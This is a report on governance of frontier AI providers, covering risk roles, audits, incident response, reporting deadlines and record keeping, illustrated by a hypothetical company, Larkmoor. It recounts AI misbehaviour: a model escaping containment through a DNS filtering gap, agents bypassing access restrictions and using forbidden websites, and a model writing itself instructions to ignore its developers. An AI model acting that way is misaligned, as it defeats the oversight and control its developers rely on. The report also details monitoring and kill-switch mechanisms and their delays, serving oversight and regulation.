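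Naming people has drawbacks. Fear of lawsuits discourages honest records here, as it does with training data, and lawyers may advise staff to raise objections by phone instead of in writing. A signatory who fears personal blame may demand more tests than the risk warrants. Larkmoor can reduce the pressure by publishing roles and keeping names in the confidential version. The drawbacks seem acceptable, because without the dissent field nobody can later tell whether a risk was considered or overlooked.

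Published documents rarely give this much detail. The *Preparedness Framework* states that the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions. So the advisory group cannot block a release by itself, but it is unclear how many people "leadership" includes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* names the two companies in its group that are responsible for compliance in the US and the EU, and assigns the Irish company's board to oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. The Code requires signatories to describe in the Model Report how they decided to proceed, but not to name who could have stopped them.

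### Four responsibilities for risk

Commitment 8 of the Code of Practice divides the management of systemic risk into four responsibilities. It presumes that a signatory has met the main requirement if people in suitable positions hold them:

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A committee of the board, or an independent body |
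| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, with managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners, keeping watch on them and carrying out risk assessments | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the arrangements are adequate | A chief audit executive or similar, with internal auditors and, where appropriate, outside ones |

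One of Larkmoor's filters recognised only English drug names. The head of research owns that risk and has to get the filter repaired. The chief risk officer should have been comparing removal rates across sources and now has to find out why nobody did. The internal auditors check whether other filters have the same weakness and report to the board's risk committee, which asks whether the repair has enough money and staff.

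The executives who run research and products are responsible for that work because they control it. They also have the most to gain from an early release, so none of them may also serve as chief risk officer. Smaller companies have lighter requirements and can assign oversight to a single board member.

The Code also requires the board to ensure that the people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and computing power. A risk team that has to borrow processors from the research team can run only the tests that team allows. Signatories must also promote a healthy risk culture. One sign the Code suggests is an anonymous survey in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns.

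A provider can fill all four positions and still give nobody clear power to stop a release except the executives who want to launch. The Code allows signatories to go ahead only if they determine that the risks are acceptable, but lets them choose who decides. The chief risk officer's duties are to support and monitor, and they don't include a veto. Larkmoor therefore added its own rule that the chief risk officer can refuse a release, which is probably the most valuable part of its allocation of responsibilities.

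*Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026 by the Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, concentrates on the four responsibilities because they most need clarification. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the commitment. It then compares the commitment with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and offers priorities for implementation and a detailed checklist. Two general principles of EU law guide the reading. Under proportionality, the demands on a provider should fit the risk. Under *effet utile*, an interpreter prefers the reading that gives a rule practical effect. Whatever its organisation chart shows, a provider would struggle under the second principle to defend an arrangement in which the chief risk officer learns of a release on the day it happens.

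*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) explains that following the Code, unlike following harmonised standards, creates no legal presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Larkmoor could therefore fully satisfy Commitment 8 and still have to persuade the AI Office that it complies with the Act.

### What internal audit adds

A chief risk officer helps run the system, so is badly placed to judge whether it works. Internal auditors work for the company but take no part in running the system, and they report directly to the board. They should have access to any internal information they need. Banks and listed companies have had internal auditors for decades.

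Outsiders already test individual AI models for dangerous capabilities, and certification bodies examine AI companies' information security. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone checks the rest, such as how a company makes decisions, whether its controls work and whether it follows its own safety framework. They propose that internal auditors do this. A chief audit executive would start with the company's most serious risks and propose an audit plan for the board to approve.

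The proposal sorts audits into three levels. Model audits check whether dangerous-capability tests reflect what the model can do and whether its filters hold under attack. Audits of the surrounding systems check access controls, logs, monitoring and the protection of weights. Governance audits check who may approve or override a release and whether bad news reaches the board. Gomez and colleagues judge that findings about a model go out of date fastest and cost the most to obtain, while findings about governance last longest and disturb engineers least.

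Those ratings could tempt a company to commission only governance audits. These cause little friction partly because they do not examine the technical systems, so a provider with complete minutes could pass one even if its monitoring had stopped working months earlier. For Larkmoor, which releases frequently, a sensible plan might be a yearly audit of the release records, a quarterly test of access controls and monitoring, and a spot check of one model evaluation. In the quarterly test, auditors could plant a fake alert and time the response.

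The paper favours an internal chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists, because a team made up entirely of employees looks less independent and an outside firm is worse at keeping secrets. It also favours auditing different subjects at different frequencies, from yearly to continuous, since frequent audits stay relevant but take up development and safety teams' time.

The auditors' independence is probably the weakest point. Gomez and colleagues cite earlier work by Schuett on how hard it is to preserve this independence in fast-moving companies still led by their founders. An auditor who reports to the board has little protection if the founder controls the board. Larkmoor could let only the board's independent members dismiss the chief audit executive, which would help if the founder cannot easily replace those members.

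### What a frontier AI framework must cover

Most of these documents stay inside the company or go only to a regulator. The frontier AI framework is the main one that the public can read. From 2028 the Illinois General Assembly requires large developers to publish one that describes how they approach ten topics:

1. using national and international standards and the industry's best practices
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them
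3. applying safeguards in response to those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs new disclosures
7. protecting unreleased weights from tampering or transfer by insiders or outsiders
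8. identifying critical safety incidents and responding to them
9. setting up internal governance to make sure that staff carry out these processes
10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including from models that get around oversight

Companies' existing safety policies address many of the same topics. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes accountability and regular updates among the elements the policies share. It also includes conditions for halting development, which Illinois does not list. A developer can discuss these conditions under the third or fourth topic, or leave them out.

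The statute covers the ninth topic in two lines, although the topic could fill a chapter. The criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) suggest what belongs there: an executive risk officer with enough resources, a system for tracking risks, an internal audit function, a board committee that oversees risk decisions, and signs of a strong risk culture, such as training and safety drills.

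Illinois requires developers to describe their approach but sets no minimum for any threshold or safeguard. Developers must comply with their own frameworks, and large ones must not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. This makes the frameworks enforceable, but it also gives developers a reason to write them vaguely. If Larkmoor promises two weeks of outside testing before every release, it breaks the law if it ever allows only six days. OpenAI, writing for California and the EU, states that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", which would be hard to violate because "may" does not oblige it to consult anyone.

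The annual outside audit that Illinois requires should discourage vague release records. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has designated senior people to carry them out and given them real power. Larkmoor could show most of this with its records. A developer that recorded only a committee's approval would need other proof that anyone could have refused the release.

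## Preparing for and handling critical situations

Providers need written procedures for two kinds of emergency. In the first, the model fails or someone misuses it. For example, an agent may break out of its test environment, or a thief may copy the weights. In the second, the model may be working as designed while the user is in danger, as when someone tells a chatbot that they want to die. Engineers can often spend half an hour checking the first kind of alert, but a user in danger needs a good reply within seconds, so the provider has to decide beforehand how the model should respond.

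Both procedures have much the same stages. Someone notices the problem, judges how serious it is, stops whatever is causing harm, limits the damage, tells the people who need to know, finds the cause, corrects it and closes the case.

### Detecting and grading an alert

OpenAI's governance framework describes an incident response plan that covers alerts from automated monitoring, staff, users' support tickets, regulators and the press. A provider needs the other sources because automated monitors detect only the problems they were built to detect. Larkmoor had no monitor checking Portuguese answers for wrong doses, so it would most likely have learned of the fever-syrup answer from the parent.

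Automated monitoring matters more in research, where there are no customers to complain. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which simple detectors read the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. The investigators are slower and use more computing power, and they examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. It estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

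Staff then grade the alert, a step known as triage. They need thresholds that they can apply at three in the morning with incomplete information. "A serious threat to public safety" invites a long discussion, whereas "a copy of the weights is on a server we do not control" is a fact that an engineer can check. Larkmoor's thresholds might look like this:

| Level | The model | The user | Response |
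|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An answer got past a filter, and nobody acted on it | Mentions self-harm years ago, and no present danger | The filter's owner looks into it within a week; the chatbot offers sources of support |
| 2 | An agent used a system it had no permission to use | Wants to die, but mentions no plan | The duty engineer pauses the job within 30 minutes unless the alert is clearly false; the crisis message appears at once |
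| 3 | Weights have left the company, or someone is hurt | Describes a method and a time | The duty director stops the model if that would help, and wakes the chief risk officer; a trained reviewer reads the conversation within minutes |

The 30-minute rule in the second row comes from OpenAI. When its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Without this rule, an engineer who was unsure would probably let an expensive training run continue until morning.

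### Who can stop a model, and how fast

The person on duty should be able to stop a model without asking anyone, and should face no penalty for an honest mistake. Restarting it can require more people. At Larkmoor, one duty director can withdraw a model, but only the chief risk officer and the head of security together can put it back. Stopping a model by mistake loses the company some hours of revenue or computing time, which is usually minor compared with the harm a dangerous model could do if left running.

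The order also has to work technically. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, a monitor sends the system the identifier of the job to be stopped. The next time that job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions briefly before checking them again. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software rejects every request by default.

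Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to other research. The models the public uses have separate emergency arrangements, so the 35 seconds does not indicate how long OpenAI would need to withdraw ChatGPT.

An incident on 20 September 2026, before OpenAI announced Control Room, shows that a fast switch does little good if nothing triggers it. A research model in training found a way onto the internet. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff should have stopped the run about two hours earlier.

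A provider should practise its response to an incident and time it from the first forbidden action to the last output. Larkmoor could start a harmless test job that imitates an escape one night without warning the duty engineer. The drill would show whether the engineer knows how to stop a job by hand, the step that seems to have caused most of the delay in September.

Some written thresholds apply to a whole development programme. Fortune (2026) reports that if a model reaches the Critical level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet the standard for that level. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July, some AI safety experts thought OpenAI's models might already have reached this level. On 7 August OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities.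 It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

The halt rule leaves OpenAI considerable discretion. The company itself judges when a model has reached the level. Read literally, the rule also lets the company end the halt once it has specified the standards, before anyone has shown that the safeguards meet them. A stricter rule would require that evidence before development resumes and specify who judges it.

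### Containment, cause and closure

Stopping the output does not undo what the model has already done. An agent may have left files on other machines or obtained passwords that still work, so staff have to close the route it used, cancel the passwords and search for copies. If thieves have the weights, switching off Larkmoor's servers will not affect their copy. Containment then mostly means finding out who has it, asking hosting companies to take it down, and warning likely targets.

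Hasty containment can destroy evidence. An engineer who wipes an infected server may erase the only record of how the intruder got in. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which covers serious incidents involving high-risk systems, a provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Larkmoor's engineers should copy the logs and the machine's state before they contain an incident, unless the delay would put someone in danger.

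Someone other than the engineers should handle notification, because people repairing a system tend to forget deadlines. That person keeps a list of the regulators, customers and outside organisations to tell. The frontier laws in California and Illinois require reports to public authorities but do not require a developer to inform an organisation its model has attacked. A provider's plan should still include a deadline for telling victims, who may need to repair their own systems. In June 2026 an agent from OpenAI bypassed restrictions on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. TechSpot reports that the authorities heard of it only in September, although OpenAI found no evidence of access to individual patient records. The dates do not show when OpenAI itself discovered the breach.

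To find the root cause, investigators keep asking what allowed each failure until they reach something that the provider can change. The model that escaped on 20 September was doing a search task and should have reached only a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to contact a public chatbot. If engineers closed only that gap, another escape could happen through a different one, because the model had also looked for a way round a restriction and the automatic shutdown had failed.

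OpenAI stopped the affected run on 20 September, then extended the pause to all training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models. Before resuming, it required confirmation that it had closed the gap and further attempts by testers to break the system. The pause ended on 1 October, but OpenAI decided not to resume training the model that had escaped and planned a new run with more work on alignment. Besides keeping training offline, the company now has systems that automatically stop a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞.

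These measures address all three causes. The pause also had a defined scope and conditions for ending it, and any provider's plan should include both. A pause with only an end date can expire before anyone has fixed the problem. However, OpenAI itself judged whether it had met the conditions. A plan could give that decision to someone outside the research team, or at least require an outside tester to sign off on it.

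Larkmoor closes a case only after someone who did not write the fix has reproduced the original failure and confirmed that the fix prevents it. The closing note lists any unfinished work, with an owner and a date for each item, and goes into the incident file that later reviewers will read. OpenAI's plan is looser, as the company "may" hold a retrospective "if needed". Requiring one after every serious incident would take little extra work.

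### When the user is in danger

California has a separate law, SB 243, for companion chatbots, which can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Since 1 January 2026, an operator without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm may not let such a chatbot engage with users. The protocol must at least include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline or a text line. The operator must publish details of the protocol on its website, but no authority approves the protocol beforehand.

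The referral is close to the fixed rule about crisis lines that Coglianese and Crum thought a legislature could write for chatbots, and it is easy to specify and test. The rest of the protocol is harder to specify and test because the law leaves the operator to decide how to recognise a person in danger and what to do beyond showing a telephone number.

Suppose a million people a day talk to Larkmoor's chatbot, and 500 of them are at real risk of suicide. A detector that catches 90% of those 500 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else produces 450 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so only about one alert in 23 concerns a person at risk. That ratio is acceptable for an automatic message, since showing a crisis number to a novelist who is discussing a character's death does almost no harm. It is far too low for sending the police to people's homes. Larkmoor therefore needs a low threshold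 for the message, a higher one for review by a trained person, and a much higher one for contacting emergency services.

Clinicians should help write the message, the rules for review and the instructions for what the model does next. Ending the conversation after giving a helpline number could leave the person alone in a crisis. If the model continues the conversation, it must not give information about methods, even if the user asks for it as fiction. Larkmoor must also test long conversations, because people may approach the subject indirectly over several weeks without any single message looking alarming.

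Human review reduces users' privacy, and some people will say less if they know that a stranger may read it. The published protocol should therefore tell users when a person may read a conversation and when the company may contact someone else. The case for review is strong when a user names a method and a time, but much weaker when a user makes a passing remark.

From 1 July 2027, operators must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year, and describe their protocols. The count will be hard to interpret because it could rise if more users are in distress or if the operator lowered its threshold for referrals. A reviewer would learn more by running a few hundred scripted conversations, some of them long and indirect, and counting how often the chatbot responded as the protocol requires.

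SB 243 excludes bots used only for customer service and certain other business purposes. It places the duty on whoever offers the companion chatbot to the public, so if another company builds one on Larkmoor's model, that company needs the protocol. Larkmoor should at least tell its customers how the model behaves in these conversations.

### What counts as an incident, and when to report it

The American frontier laws use a narrow term, "critical safety incident". The Illinois General Assembly lists four kinds:

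- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

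California's definition is the same, and New York's amended act largely follows it. Only the fourth kind can apply before anyone is harmed. The European rules cover a wider range of harm, and the EU's Code of Practice also counts serious cybersecurity breaches even when nobody is hurt.

| Rule | What the provider reports | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California frontier law | Critical safety incidents | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
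| New York frontier law | Much the same | 72 hours | The state |
| Illinois frontier law | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure or a widespread infringement; 10 days for a death; 15 days for the rest | National market surveillance authority |
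| EU Code of Practice (models with systemic risk) | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights | 2 days for infrastructure; 5 days for a breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for the rest | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |

California and Illinois also require a developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of finding that a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone. But a theft of weights becomes a "critical safety incident" only after it has injured someone. If Larkmoor learns that thieves plan to use its stolen model against a hospital tomorrow, the 24-hour rule may not apply until the first patient is hurt. Larkmoor should call the police anyway, and any sensible plan would tell staff to do so without waiting for a lawyer.

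The starting point of each deadline matters nearly as much as its length. California's 15 days run from the discovery of the incident, according to the enacted text as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, although a California State Assembly analysis described them as running from the incident itself. A developer with poor monitoring may discover an incident months late, or never. In Illinois the period begins when the developer learns enough to believe reasonably that an incident has occurred, so Larkmoor could not gain time there by delaying the formal finding. Article 73 sets maximum times, but the provider must report immediately once it has established a link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It may send an incomplete report first.

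### One theft on several clocks

Suppose it is the spring of 2028, when all these rules apply. At nine on a Monday morning, Larkmoor's engineers confirm that someone has copied the weights of the current release to an outside server, but nobody is hurt.

| Time since Larkmoor learned of the theft | What happens | What Larkmoor must report |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0, Monday | Engineers confirm the theft | Code of Practice: a cybersecurity breach, by hour 120 (Saturday). American laws: nothing yet |
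| Hour 96, Friday | A security firm finds that a stolen copy ran an attack on a hospital in Lyon. Two patients were injured, and the attackers have threatened three more hospitals | California and Illinois: tell an appropriate authority by hour 120 (Saturday). Illinois and New York: full report by hour 168 (the second Monday). California: full report by day 19. Code: serious harm to health, by day 19 |
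| Day 9 | One of the patients dies | Code: a death, by day 14 on a cautious reading. Illinois and California: Larkmoor may amend its reports |
| Until the case is resolved | The search for the stolen copy goes on | Code: an update at least every four weeks |
| Afterwards | Police seize the last known copy | Code: a final report within 60 days |

On a cautious reading, the ten-day deadline for a death runs from Friday, when Larkmoor learned that its model was involved. Larkmoor could argue that the period starts with the death, which would give it until day 19, but it gains little by waiting. The two-day deadline for infrastructure probably does not apply, because the disruption must be both serious and irreversible, and the hospital restored its systems the next morning.

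Article 73 does not apply either, because it covers high-risk systems and the stolen general-purpose model is not a high-risk system that Larkmoor supplied. If the intruder had altered the model behind Larkmoor's hiring tool to rank disabled applicants last, Larkmoor would probably have had up to 15 days to report a breach of fundamental rights under Article 73. The American laws would not have required a report, since unfair rejection is not a bodily injury.

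In the most troubling version, Friday's news never comes, and the thieves use the model quietly or sell it. Larkmoor reports the theft to the AI Office within five days, but none of the three state frontier laws ever requires a report, even though the developer has permanently lost control of a frontier model.

The laws can also differ on whether a provider must report a user's death. If a man kills himself after months of conversations in which Larkmoor's chatbot encouraged him, the Code may well require a report within ten days, because it covers deaths to which a model led indirectly. Under the American laws, Larkmoor could argue that it need not report the death because it never lost control of the model. Illinois does not define "loss of control", so a court might disagree, but the phrase fits an escaped agent better than a chatbot giving harmful replies. SB 243 would only require Larkmoor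 to include the man's referrals in a yearly total.

### Reporting too much and too little

The break-in at Hugging Face is a real case that may or may not meet the American definition. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. Because nobody was injured, only the fourth kind of incident could apply. The models were in a cybersecurity evaluation with reduced safeguards, so OpenAI could argue that the evaluation was designed to provoke such conduct. A regulator could reply that it was designed to provoke hacking, not deception of OpenAI. They would then have to settle whether the models had used deception and whether the event showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, and careful lawyers could easily reach different answers within the deadline.

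OpenAI has since adopted a wider voluntary rule. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any employee can flag suspected misbehaviour by a model. The company publishes simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Cases that need a larger investigation have no fixed deadline. Employees who think an incident should be public can appeal to senior leaders if colleagues overrule them.

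In one of the six incidents disclosed in September, a model searched public code for leaked access keys. In another, a model wrote itself instructions to ignore messages from its developers, and in a third, agents uploaded a workbook to public websites despite orders to use only local files. No deaths or injuries were reported in any of the six, so most would probably fall outside the American definition. Regulators still need this kind of evidence, because each incident reveals a weakness in controls that a more capable model could exploit. However, OpenAI decides which track a case belongs on, and the earliest of the six had happened the previous October.

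A legal duty to report every such event could lead companies to report too much. Larkmoor's monitors may produce thousands of alerts a month, most of them trivial or false. If Larkmoor forwarded them all to protect itself, a small state office could miss the one that mattered. Lawyers have an incentive to recommend reporting everything when a company can be fined for failing to report but not for reporting needlessly. Very short deadlines worsen the problem because staff must report before they know what happened.

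For now, under-reporting seems the greater danger. The definitions are narrow, and the developer is the first to judge whether an event fits them. In California the fine can reach $1 million per violation (CalMatters, 2025), at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer large enough to be liable. Illinois allows up to $3 million for later violations. Bad publicity or a lawsuit could cost far more, so a developer unsure whether an event qualifies has reason to conclude that it doesn't.

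Several provisions counter the incentive to stay silent about incidents. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and Illinois has a similar exemption, so a report does not automatically become public. Members of the public can also report incidents in both states. Both states protect employees responsible for critical safety risks who disclose serious dangers or violations, and someone on the incident team will usually know if managers decided not to report. California must publish anonymised totals each year from January 2027, and Illinois from January 2029.

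A better rule would separate urgent events from near misses. The law could require developers to report within 72 hours any confirmed theft of frontier weights and any model escape that reached an outside system, whether or not anyone was hurt. They could report lesser failures quarterly, in a standard format that lets officials compare companies. Aviation offers a precedent for reporting near misses, as American pilots have sent confidential reports of them to NASA since 1976. Some of the quarterly reports would be unimportant, but officials could read them without the pressure of an emergency.

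Before the law changes, Larkmoor can already use the widest definition that applies to it, which is mostly the Code's, as its internal threshold for opening an incident file. A lawyer can decide separately which authorities to notify. Engineers can then start the procedure without first asking whether anyone has been injured. If Larkmoor decides not to report a case, the file should give the reason and the name of the person who decided, so that a later reviewer can check whether the company keeps resolving doubts in its own favour.

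## Keeping records that a reviewer can rely on

Larkmoor's incident procedure is a document because it sets out what the duty engineer should do when an alert comes in, while the file on what an engineer did one night in March is a record. A company can write a good procedure in an afternoon, and a reviewer who reads it learns only what managers intended. The reviewer needs records to find out whether anyone followed it.

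Gomez and colleagues mention two companies whose conduct fell short of their documents. Equifax, a credit agency, had risk registers and policies for handling incidents before its 2017 data breach, but it left known weaknesses unpatched, and attackers exploited them. Boeing had written procedures for the 737 MAX, but audits of its operations found that staff systematically failed to follow them.

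In *Traccia*, Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about AI compliance, which they find "largely document-driven rather than evidence-based". They work for a company that makes a record-keeping tool, so they stand to gain from this conclusion, but the older cases suggest that the problem is real.

### What a usable record contains

Suppose an alert goes off at Larkmoor because an agent has used a system without permission, and the 30-minute limit for pausing the job starts to run. A usable record of that night has six parts:

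| Part | Entry | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Alert at 03:12:08, pause at 03:31:40 | Work out that the pause took 19 minutes and 32 seconds |
| Actor | Duty engineer, using her own login | Compare the name with the rota, and interview her |
| Model version | Test version of release 34, with the fingerprint of its weights; filter set 11 | Find the tests of that exact version |
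| Input to the decision | The alert and the 40 lines of agent activity on her screen | Judge the decision by what she knew |
| Outcome | Job paused, two passwords cancelled | Look for both events in the logs of other systems |
| Rule applied | Incident procedure, version 7, step 3 | Read the rule as it stood that night |

An entry such as "alert handled in line with procedure" has none of these parts. It records only the engineer's conclusion, which a reviewer can accept or reject but not check.

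People tend to leave out the input and the rule. The engineer did not know at 03:12 whether the alert was genuine. A reviewer will know, and without a record of the input will judge her with hindsight. The version of the rule matters because rules change. If Larkmoor cuts the limit to 15 minutes in June, a reviewer with only the new procedure would wrongly count the March pause as a breach.

An agent's work needs a more detailed log, since a single task can involve hundreds of steps. Naik and colleagues describe tree-structured logs, in which each search, tool call or message is linked to the step that caused it. A reviewer can start at a forbidden action and trace it back to the instruction or web page that prompted it.

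Under the European Union's AI Act, high-risk systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. For most of these systems, the Act states the logs' purposes, such as spotting risks and monitoring the system after sale, but lets the provider decide what to record. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. This list omits the model version and the rule applied, so a provider should add both.

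Missing log entries can also mislead a reviewer. If a monitor records only problems, its log looks the same when it has crashed as when nothing has gone wrong. Larkmoor's monitors therefore write an entry every minute, even when there is nothing to report, and number every entry so that a missing one leaves a gap in the numbering.

### How long to keep records

The main retention rules differ in length and in starting point:

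| Record | Rule | How long | Counted from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation of a high-risk system | EU AI Act, Article 18 | 10 years | The system's arrival on the market or first use |
| Automatic logs of a high-risk system, where the provider controls them | EU AI Act, Article 19 | At least 6 months | Creation of the log |
| Description of a model with systemic risk, its evaluations and its safeguards | EU Code of Practice | At least 10 years | The model's arrival on the market |
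| Information about serious incidents | EU Code of Practice | At least 5 years | The incident or the record, whichever is later |
| Key decisions about systemic risk | EU Code of Practice | No period given | – |
| Full audit report | Illinois frontier law | As long as a frontier model is deployed, plus 5 years | End of deployment |
| Originals of redacted passages | Illinois frontier law | 5 years | Not stated |

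The start date of a retention period can move its end date by years. In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the ten years for keeping old versions of a model's documentation began when the provider withdrew the model, but in the final Code they begin when the model goes on sale. If Larkmoor sells a model from 2028 to 2031, it may discard the documentation in 2038 under the final Code, instead of 2041 under the draft.

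The lack of a set retention period for key decisions is a more serious weakness. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes a ten-year minimum for detailed records of safety and risk management. But in the Code's safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), that minimum applies to the technical descriptions, evaluations and safeguards. Signatories must "keep track of" their key decisions, but need not compile them until the AI Office asks. An account that staff write after a request, perhaps two years after the release, is closer to a document than to a record. Larkmoor should keep its one-page release records for the same ten years as the evaluations they rely on.

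The Illinois wording is ambiguous for a company that always has a model on sale. If "a frontier model" means any of Larkmoor's models, the five years will not begin until Larkmoor leaves the business. If it means the models the audit covered, they begin when Larkmoor withdraws the last of those. The cautious course is to keep every audit report indefinitely, which costs almost nothing.

Six months of logs is too little for an annual audit. The EU's six-month minimum covers high-risk systems such as Larkmoor's hiring tool, and the Illinois act sets no period for ordinary logs, so Larkmoor might well keep all its logs for only six months. An auditor who starts on 1 January 2029 to review 2028 would then find logs only from July onwards, and none from the launches of four or five releases earlier in the year.

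Auditors rarely start on 1 January. If logs are kept for six months and an auditor starts reviewing the previous year on 1 March, the surviving logs begin on 1 September and cover 122 of that year's 366 days, or one third. More logs expire as she works, and by the end of May only those from December are left.

To cover the whole year, Larkmoor has to keep logs for twelve months plus the wait before the audit and the length of the audit itself. With a two-month wait and a three-month audit, that makes 17 months, so 18 is a sensible minimum. The logs are fairly easy to store. If a log entry without the text of the conversation takes up a kilobyte, a million conversations a day for 18 months come to about 550 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk.

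Incident records need an exception to the normal deletion schedule. Gomez and colleagues include a sample audit finding in which a company's standard deletion removed key conversation data before anyone investigated. Among other fixes, they suggest keeping flagged sessions for longer, for example 90 days. Ninety days is long enough for a prompt investigation but not for a yearly audit, so Larkmoor freezes the relevant logs as soon as someone opens an incident file. Public bodies do the same on a larger scale. The Welsh Government's *Records Management Code of Practice for Health and Social Care 2022* barred health bodies from destroying records during two public inquiries until the inquiries issued guidance.

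The NHS guidance *Management of records when the minimum retention period is reached* goes further and forbids automatic deletion. Nobody could review a million conversations a day individually, but a provider can follow the principle by having a named person approve each deletion rule and having the software log every batch it deletes. A reviewer can then tell routine deletion from an attempt to hide a mistake.

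### Protecting records against later changes

In the transparency chapter of the Code, the European Union asks signatories to check documented information for quality and integrity and to protect it from "unintended alterations". A reviewer has more reason to worry about deliberate alterations, because the people with the most to lose after a serious incident may also have access to the logs.

The simplest protection is append-only storage, which accepts new entries but blocks changes to old ones, including deletion, before a set date. The administrator may be able to switch this restriction off, so that role should go to someone outside the teams whose work the log describes.

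Each log entry includes a fingerprint, or hash, of the entry before it, which makes changes visible. If someone changes entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in entry 501. They can correct the copy, but that changes entry 501's fingerprint, and the mismatch moves to entry 502. Someone with full control of the system could recalculate every fingerprint to the end of the log and leave no mismatch.

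Larkmoor therefore sends the latest fingerprint to an outside custodian every night. Someone who rewrites the log in June cannot change the fingerprint that the custodian received in March, so the rewritten log will not match it. The custodian learns nothing about the contents, because nobody can reconstruct the text of a detailed log from its fingerprint.

Outside custody would also fill a gap in the Illinois audit. The Illinois General Assembly lets a developer stop the auditor from copying, keeping or removing material. The developer must keep the full audit report, while the state receives a redacted one. Larkmoor could therefore hold the only complete copy of the evidence against it. If the auditor kept only fingerprints of the report and of the files she had examined, Larkmoor's material would stay confidential, and anyone could later check whether the files had changed.

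None of this helps if an entry was false when someone wrote it, so reviewers have to compare the log with other sources to check that it is both accurate and complete. To check accuracy, they can pick a few alerts from the log and ask the engineers, separately, what happened on those nights. They can also ask engineers about the worst night they remember and then look for it in the log, which tests whether entries are missing. Invoices can help reviewers find other gaps. If Larkmoor paid for 9,000 hours of computing and its job log accounts for 7,800, someone ran jobs that the log does not show.

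Interviews are a poor substitute for records, however. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed questions, not on direct inspection of sensitive evidence. METR was honest about where the evidence was strong and where it was limited, but a reader of such a review still has to largely trust the company's answers.

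### Redaction

A developer that publishes documents under the Illinois act may redact passages when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years.

Suppose Larkmoor's auditor finds that a monitor misses certain kinds of agent activity. Larkmoor could replace the passage describing this with a note: "Two sentences removed. They describe a weakness in our monitoring that we have not yet repaired. Reason: cybersecurity." An attacker would learn little from this note, but a journalist could ask in six months whether the weakness had been repaired. "Confidential information removed" would give her nothing to follow up, and it arguably fails to describe the character of the redaction.

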